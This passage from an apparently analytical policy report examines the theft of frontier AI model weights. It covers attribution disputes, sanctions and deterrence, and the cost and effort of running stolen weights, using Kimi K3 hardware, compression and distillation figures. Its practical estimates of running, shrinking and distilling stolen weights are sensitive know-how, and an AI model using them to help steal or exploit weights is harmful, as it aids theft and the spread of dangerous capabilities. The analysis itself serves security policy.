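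Huawei's research laboratory denied the next day that it had built on another company's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the accusers also cited an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code. Huawei said that it had used open-source components and labelled them properly, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The notice is good evidence of shared code but not of shared weights. Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* reported that an anonymous person who claimed to work at Huawei then alleged that the company had used outside models. The accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

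The resemblance is worth taking seriously, because the accusers used the method called PDF in the table above, which did very well there. Yet in a February 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu among models "of unclear origin". If experts can't settle a case in which anyone can download both models, a government accused of theft can easily say that the evidence is disputed.

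A South Korean dispute ended much faster. On 1 January 2026, the head of a start-up claimed that Upstage, another start-up, had derived a model from a Chinese one, citing 96.8 percent similarity in certain parameters. Upstage replied that those parameters are similar in nearly all models, and showed its full training record at a public session the next day. The accuser apologised on 3 January, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. An innocent developer can clear itself this way, but refusing to open the records doesn't prove guilt, because companies have other reasons to keep them secret.

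False matches can also be deliberate. *SELF* (2025) shows that a dishonest accuser can choose inputs that make a version of HuRef match two unrelated models. This gives an accused state another excuse to dismiss a match, although a developer could respond by letting independent experts run several different tests.

### Whose model it is and who took it

Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only the model's developer. If a frontier model appeared on a public site, its developer might confirm within hours that it was genuine and still not know whether a spy, a criminal or an employee had taken it.

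A developer could learn a little more by giving each data centre or customer a slightly different copy of the weights. A leaked file would then show which copy was stolen, but not who stole it, because several people may have had access to that copy and an outsider could have broken in.

To identify the thief, investigators need other evidence, such as records of the break-in, the servers the thief used, or an informant. How long this takes varies widely. The FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures less than a month after it became public. Prosecutors took more than two years to charge the Chinese officers accused of the Equifax theft, and nobody has publicly identified the Shadow Brokers.

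The original thief is harder to identify once the weights have spread. If one government steals the weights and gives them to another, and a criminal then steals them from the second government and publishes them, investigators tracing the public copy would reach the criminal first. A government may also know who stole the weights and stay silent, to protect its sources or because it wants something else from the thief.

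### What exposure has cost states

The United States announced no sanctions over the OPM theft, and the officers charged over Equifax are not known to have been taken into custody. But an indictment makes foreign travel risky. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, in 2018. An American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison for trying to steal jet-engine technology, and he went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024. In 2025 Italy arrested another Chinese national, Xu Zewei, whom American prosecutors accuse of taking part in the Hafnium attacks on Exchange servers. Such arrests may frighten individual hackers but probably matter much less to the governments that employ them.

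Russia has faced somewhat heavier penalties. After the theft of Democratic Party emails, the United States expelled 35 Russian officials and sanctioned two intelligence services. According to the US government, Russian intelligence nevertheless carried out the SolarWinds attack in 2020. The United States then expelled ten more officials, sanctioned several technology companies and restricted trade in Russian government debt.

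There is some evidence that a credible threat of punishment can deter theft. In September 2015, with American sanctions reportedly in preparation, Xi Jinping agreed with Barack Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets to benefit its companies. FireEye later reported a large fall in Chinese intrusions, but the fall had begun about a year before the agreement, and American officials later accused China of breaking its promise. The agreement also didn't cover ordinary spying, and a government could easily describe the theft of a frontier model that way.

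The harshest penalty in these cases fell on a company, the Chinese memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua. In October 2018 the United States restricted American supplies to Jinhua, and prosecutors soon accused it of conspiring to steal designs from Micron, an American company. Jinhua depended on American equipment, so the restrictions crippled its plans. An American judge acquitted it in 2024, but by then it had lost more than five years.

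Broader trade measures can cost a country far more. When the United States imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, it cited hacking along with several other complaints about China's treatment of foreign technology. But this meant China could not have avoided the tariffs just by forgoing one theft.

### The American response to distillation

The US government was slow to punish the Chinese companies it accused of distilling American models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* described the companies' position as "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost". It proposed adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to a company. If that failed, it said, the government could bar them from American cloud computing, sanction individual engineers and finally block the companies'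 dealings altogether.

An American interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies in 2025, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). A thief therefore has reason to hope for similar restraint, even if officials approve a penalty.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large amounts of advanced American computing power that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad. Z.AI's next flagship model was already behind schedule, partly because American developers had got better at blocking distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule could delay the model further, into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases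 to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

These penalties are serious, but it is doubtful that they deter much. The United States was restricting access to chips long before the distillation dispute, and a company that expects to lose that access anyway gains little by behaving well. The United States also can't threaten a company with a penalty it has already imposed. It put Z.AI on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping the Chinese military, yet in September 2026 American agencies still named Z.AI as one of the companies distilling American models.

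The restrictions could even make theft more tempting. A developer that cannot distil American models or quickly train its own has more use for a stolen model, although it would still need chips to run it.

### Whether a state with a lot at stake would be deterred

A rough estimate of what a state risks by publishing stolen weights is

> chance of recognition × chance of attribution × chance of a serious response × cost of that response

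Suppose the developer has a 90 percent chance of recognising the model, investigators then have a 50 percent chance of identifying the thief convincingly, and the victim's government has a 40 percent chance of responding seriously. If the response would cost $50 billion in lost trade, the expected cost is 18 percent of that, or $9 billion. If the state instead keeps the model in a guarded building and the chance of recognition is only 5 percent, the expected cost is $500 million. (These numbers are invented, and the developer might discover the break-in even if it never sees the copy.)

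The difference of $8.5 billion is the extra deterrent against publishing. It would probably deter a government that expected to gain only a few months on a commercial rival, but not one that feared permanent military inferiority, which might reasonably accept a loss many times larger. Past penalties therefore give a state a reason to be discreet, but they are unlikely to stop it from publishing when the stakes are highest.

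A threat of much heavier sanctions would deter the thief only if the thief believed it, but China can retaliate. Its most consequential option, according to Just Security, is to limit its exports of critical minerals. Sharing stolen weights is also harder to deter than publishing them, because a private exchange between two governments leaves the developer much less evidence that the weights are its own.

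### What exposure costs criminals

Police catch many young extortionists within a year.

| Case | When the crimes began or took place | First known arrest or charge | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsus$ | December 2021 | January 2022 | Six weeks |
| Thefts from customers of the data company Snowflake | April 2024 | October 2024 | Six months |
| PowerSchool | December 2024 | May 2025 | Five months |
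| TeamPCP | Late 2025 | August 2026 | Nine months or so |

The table leaves out people whom police never caught, so it overstates a criminal's chance of being caught. That chance also depends a great deal on where the hacker lives. American and British authorities named Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, as the leader of LockBit in May 2024, but no arrest seems to have followed.

Even a quick arrest may not stop the next leak. British police arrested two teenage members of the hacking group Lapsus$ in January 2022 and released them while the investigation continued. The group broke into Nvidia the following month. One of the teenagers, Arion Kurtaj, was on bail that September when he hacked Rockstar Games and posted about 90 clips of an unfinished Grand Theft Auto game. In December 2023 a judge sent him to a secure hospital indefinitely. The other, who was 17, received a youth rehabilitation order.

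An early arrest could be more useful in a theft of weights, because police might seize the only copy before the thief had sold or published it. But deadlines in extortion cases are often a week or so, and most of the arrests in the table took months. Police would also have to find every accomplice with a copy, and an accomplice who expected to be arrested next might publish the weights first.

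## Whether size, serving needs and ageing limit later holders

An accomplice who publishes stolen weights does little harm if hardly anyone can run them. Frontier models are huge, need expensive chips and often special software, and soon go out of date. Banerjee thinks a thief without many chips couldn't compete with the developer for customers. Onward spread could still matter, because someone who only wants answers to a few dangerous questions doesn't need to compete with anyone and may need very little hardware.

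Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, is a good test of both claims because it is one of the largest models the public can download and several outsiders have measured what it takes to run.

### The size of the file

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. The real file is slightly larger because the 4-bit format used for most of the model adds a scaling factor for every 32 numbers, and the attention layers and some other parts are in a more precise format, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a profile by a chip research firm. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*, an account by a small company that serves open-weight models, gives the total as about 1.56 terabytes.

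Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, copying it takes

> 1.56 trillion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second ≈ 12,500 seconds

or about three and a half hours. On a 100-megabit home connection it takes about a day and a half, and the file fits on one 2-terabyte drive. Size therefore hardly hinders one willing holder from giving the model to another.

### The servers

K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so it runs faster than its size suggests. But the next token may need different parameters, so a fast service keeps the whole model in the chips' own memory.

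A server with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators, at 141 gigabytes each, has about 1.1 terabytes of memory. K3 needs two such servers, which leaves around 700 gigabytes of working memory for keeping track of conversations in progress. A single server with eight newer B300s is enough. The server counts in the table come from SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the instructions for a widely used serving program. The H100 and H200 prices come from GMI Cloud and the MI350X price from DigitalOcean, both of which rent out servers. Kummer reports in *It's Time to Deploy* paying the B300 price two days after Moonshot released the weights.

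| Type of server | Memory per server | Servers needed | Total rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia H100s | 640 GB | 4 | $64 |
| 8 Nvidia H200s | 1,128 GB | 2 | $42 |
| 8 AMD MI350Xs | 2,304 GB | 1 | $38 |
| 8 Nvidia B300s | 2,304 GB | 1 | $57 |

Kummer gives July 2026 average prices for a single B300 of $8.69 an hour on demand and $3.18 an hour for spare capacity, which the provider can usually take back at short notice. At those prices, a whole server would cost about $25 to $70 an hour.

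Older chips are cheap to rent but inefficient. At about 150 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a million tokens at $4.85 on H200s and $0.30 on the newer B300s.

People have also shrunk K3 by storing its weights less precisely. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* offers an 861-gigabyte version that picks the same next token as the original about 90 percent of the time, and a 594-gigabyte version that does so about 79 percent of the time. The smaller one needs 610 gigabytes of memory, which a Mac Studio linked to a second machine can supply. Disagreeing on one token in five could matter a good deal in long tasks, where early mistakes affect everything that follows. Shrinking a model also takes skill. Unsloth tested another group's version of roughly the same size and found it far worse, though Unsloth was judging a competitor. *Aggressive Compression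 Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that weights can be made 10 to 100 times smaller than usual practice would suggest if the holder accepts a resource-intensive restoration afterwards.

### One user, a criminal group and a state

The cost of running K3 depends much more on how many copies a holder wants to use at once than on the size of the file.

| Holder | Assumed use | Hardware | Approximate cost |
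|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 100 long answers, a million tokens in all | One B300 server for 3.5 hours | $220 |
| Criminal group | 900 customers, 45 of them active at once | One to three B300 servers | $41,000 to $124,000 a month |
| State | 10,000 agents working at once | 300 to 2,500 B300s | $17 million to $139 million a year |

For a single user, Kummer measured between 77 and 101 tokens a second in one conversation. At 80 a second, a million tokens takes about three and a half hours and costs just under $200, plus about $20 for loading the model. This is very expensive per token, and Kummer's own light use cost about 14 times as much as Moonshot's paid service. But someone who wants help with a weapon cares about the total, and $220 is not much of an obstacle. Renting a server also leaves a payment record, which may deter some people more than the price.

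The criminal group's range is wide because two tests of similar B300 servers gave very different results. Kummer's server produced 5,240 tokens a second at full load, enough for about 200 conversations at 20 to 27 tokens a second each. Umans was confident of serving only 16 requests at once while keeping every reply above 32 tokens a second. Much of the difference probably comes from the workload, since Umans sent a new prompt of about 8,000 tokens with each request.

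The earlier estimate of revenue for a resale service of this size was $54,000 a month. At Kummer's rent, a group with that revenue would make a small profit if it needed one server and lose a lot if it needed three. Spare capacity would cut the rent to between about $19,000 and $56,000 a month. Renting out a stolen model therefore looks less profitable than reselling access that somebody else pays for, unless the group can charge more for an unfiltered model.

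The state's range comes from the same two sources. The low figure assumes Kummer's full-load speed, and the high one assumes Umans' best arrangement, in which two B300 servers handled 64 requests at once. The cost is based on Kummer's average price of $6.33 an hour for reserved chips. A rich state could easily afford either amount. A poor or heavily sanctioned one might struggle to get the chips at any price, though SGLang's instructions also cover Huawei's Ascend chips, which are outside American control.

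Hardware therefore limits how much a later holder can do with a model, but does not stop the holder from using it. The need for hardware would seriously hinder a holder trying to run a research programme with thousands of agents, but would only slightly hinder one seeking help with a single weapon.

K3 is only a stand-in for a stolen closed model, since the leading American companies don't publish the size of theirs. A model with twice as many parameters as K3, each stored in 8 bits, would take up 5.6 terabytes and take about half a day to copy at 1 gigabit per second. Running it would require three B300 servers at about $170 an hour. If it ran at the same speed as K3, the single user would pay around $600 for the 100 answers, and perhaps several times that if the model reasoned for longer before answering.

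### Software for an unfamiliar model

A later holder also needs a program that performs the model's calculations in the right order. Even if the thief can work out the architecture from the weights, writing an efficient program for an unusual design is a separate job.

K3 is an example of an unusual design. In most language models, the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, keep a growing record of the conversation. In 69 of K3's 93 layers, a fixed-size summary replaces this record, and the model overwrites the summary at every token. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains that existing software relied on earlier entries in the record never changing. This let the software, for example, reuse its work on a document when a second question about the same document arrived. The engineers had to rebuild this and several other features for K3.

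Much of their remaining work only made the model faster. K3 first ran in SGLang at 44 tokens a second for a single user, and fifteen rounds of improvements, many for particular Nvidia chips, raised this to about 113. A holder who skipped those improvements would wait about two and a half times as long for an answer, which would be a nuisance for one person but would add a large cost for a state.

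Unnoticed errors are a more serious problem. An early version of one SGLang component had a slightly wrong formula, which made the model's internal summary drift from its correct value while the answers still looked right. Kummer at first left out a setting, so K3 skipped its reasoning whenever the program asked for answers in a fixed format. K3 found 42 percent of the warning signs in a set of company filings without the setting and 61 percent with it. Kummer could compare both results with Moonshot's own service, which found 64 percent. Someone with a stolen copy of a model that is on sale can buy access and make the same comparison. If the model is unreleased, the holder has no official service to compare against and might run a damaged version for months.

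Much serving software also works only on particular chips. SGLang uses different code for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei hardware, and most of its K3 setups still need final checks. If a developer served its model on Google's TPU chips and the thief stole the serving code too, a holder with Nvidia chips would still have to rewrite much of that code.

Finally, a developer gives its model tools such as web search, retrieval (looking things up in a database) and a program that lets the model act as an agent. Tools can make a big difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many fields, K3 scored 43.5 percent without tools and 56.0 percent with them. But ordinary substitutes for the developer's tools seem to work well. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, K3 scored 67.5 percent with Moonshot's agent program and 67.3 percent with another one. On another coding test, it did slightly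 better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with Moonshot's program. A private database of laboratory results would be much harder to replace than a search tool.

### How long outside engineers took

Outsiders had K3 running almost at once. SGLang and vLLM, another open-source serving program, supported it on 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights. vLLM also supported K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, on its release day, 4 November. According to vLLM (2025), it had supported DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model with a new kind of attention, on release day in September 2025.

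These dates are weak evidence about a stolen model, because the engineers had a lot of help. According to vLLM (2026), Moonshot shared details of the architecture before the release and contributed the first version of the code, while Nvidia and AMD wrote code for their own chips. Moonshot also gave some companies, including Baseten, early access to the weights. *Kimi K3 is here. Try it now* describes Baseten's first attempts to generate a single token. Umans had no early access but still served K3 on the first day, which it credits to the finished software from SGLang and vLLM.

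Much of the design was already public as well. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, which Moonshot had released the year before, with one new component that resembles part of an Nvidia model. A secret American model might have several components that nobody outside its developer has seen.

No public case shows how long a skilled team would take without help. A reasonable guess seems to be a few weeks for a slow but working version and a few months for a fast one. The work may take less time, because AI models can now do some of it. Moonshot, for example, lists improving chip code among K3's uses.

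A later holder might not have to write the software that runs the model, because once the first thief has a working program, it can hand that over with the weights. The delay therefore mostly affects the first thief. If somebody published the weights alone, volunteers would probably write the software, as they did for LLaMA in 2023. But the companies and established projects that made K3 easy to use would probably stay away from a stolen model, so progress would be slower than it was for K3.

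### Smaller models made from the stolen one

A thief can also use the stolen model to train a smaller one, and this distilled model can spread to people who couldn't run the original. For example, a distilled model with 30 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 15 gigabytes. It can be copied in two minutes over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection and fits in the memory of a good gaming graphics card.

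Having the weights makes distillation easier. Developers limit customers' queries, watch for suspicious patterns, and often hide the model's reasoning. These measures don't restrict someone who runs the model privately. That person can also record the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. These probabilities provide much more information for training a smaller model than the final text does. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled through queries alone usually do significantly worse than the original. Access to the weights should narrow that gap, though a much smaller model will still lose some ability.

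Producing the training examples takes little hardware. At Kummer's full-load price of about $3 per million tokens, 100,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each would cost about $1,500 and keep one B300 server busy for just over a day. Training the smaller model would cost extra.

A distilled model is most worrying when it keeps one dangerous skill and drops everything else, because it could then be small enough to run on a laptop and still be useful to a criminal. This weakens the argument that hardware needs limit later holders, since a first thief with plenty of chips can do the compute-heavy distillation for everyone else.

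### How quickly a stolen copy ages

Ageing limits later holders more than size does, because a stolen copy offers little once a free model matches it. Lohn said in April 2026 that Chinese models had tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders, and Webster gave a similar figure in July. The gap may be shorter on some tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5 first became available in June, and the weights of Moonshot's K3 followed within two months. In Moonshot's table of results, K3 beat Fable 5 on three of the nine coding tests and Anthropic's less advanced Opus 4.8 on all nine. The Wire China reported that K3 also displaced Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for frontend coding (building the visible part of websites and apps) within a day of being announced.

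The gap may have been larger than those results suggest, partly because Moonshot chose the tests. In Kummer's work on company filings, Opus 4.8 found 73 percent of the warning signs, compared with 61 to 64 percent for K3. Fable 5's scores may also understate how well a stolen copy would perform. On one of the coding tests, 35 percent of Fable 5's tasks triggered a fallback, which Moonshot says may have hurt its performance. Anthropic applies these fallbacks in its own service, so a thief running the weights would probably avoid them and get somewhat better performance.

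For a model that is already on sale, a lag of two to eight months seems a fair range, with six as the middle estimate. The time during which a later holder has something new is then

> lag after release − time from release to theft − time before the copy is passed on − time to get it running

A theft before release adds time instead of subtracting it. The table assumes a six-month lag and one month to get the model running.

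| When the first thief takes it | What the first thief does | Months in which a later holder has something new |
|---|---|---|
| One month after release | Publishes it at once | 4 |
| One month after release | Guards it for three months, then sells it | 1 |
| One month after release | Guards it for a year, then loses it | None |
| Four months before release | Publishes it at once | 9 |
| Four months before release | Guards it for three months, then sells it | 6 |

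If the lag were two months, a later holder would get nothing new from any of the thefts after release. If it were eight months, each positive figure would rise by two months.

Accidental leaks also matter less under this calculation. In the earlier example of five holders, each with a 5 percent yearly hazard, the chance of a leak was 39 percent over two years but only about 12 percent in the first six months, while the model is still ahead of the free ones. Most leaks in that example would therefore happen after free models had caught up. A state that guards its copy well for half a year removes much of the danger from a later leak, even if it becomes careless afterwards.

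This holds only while companies keep releasing strong open models. The lag would grow if China restricted the release of its best models, or if American developers stopped distillation. It could also shrink quickly, since a single good release can cut it by months.

### Unreleased models and specialised abilities

The six-month estimate doesn't apply to a model its developer has never released. Lohn notes that outsiders can't test Anthropic's Mythos, so China would have to steal it to learn what it can do. Open developers also can't distil a model whose answers they never see, so they may take longer to match it, and nobody outside the company would know when they had done so.

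How much a later holder gains from such a model depends on what the model is used for. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster. A state with tens of thousands of chips could benefit enormously from that, while a small group with one server would gain little. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws might be valuable to both, because a single important flaw can be worth far more than the computing needed to find it.

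General test scores can also hide large gaps in particular skills. K3 came close to the leaders on most tests, but it scored 23.4 percent on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, against 32.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In biology, the gap might last for years if developers of open models remove dangerous material from their training data. A stolen model would then give a later holder knowledge that free models lacked, even long after they had caught up in programming and writing.

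Some specialised models are also small. A biology model with 10 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would take up 20 gigabytes. Anyone could copy it in under three minutes at 1 gigabit per second and run it on one good chip. If no open model had the same ability, its size and age would do little to stop later holders from using it.
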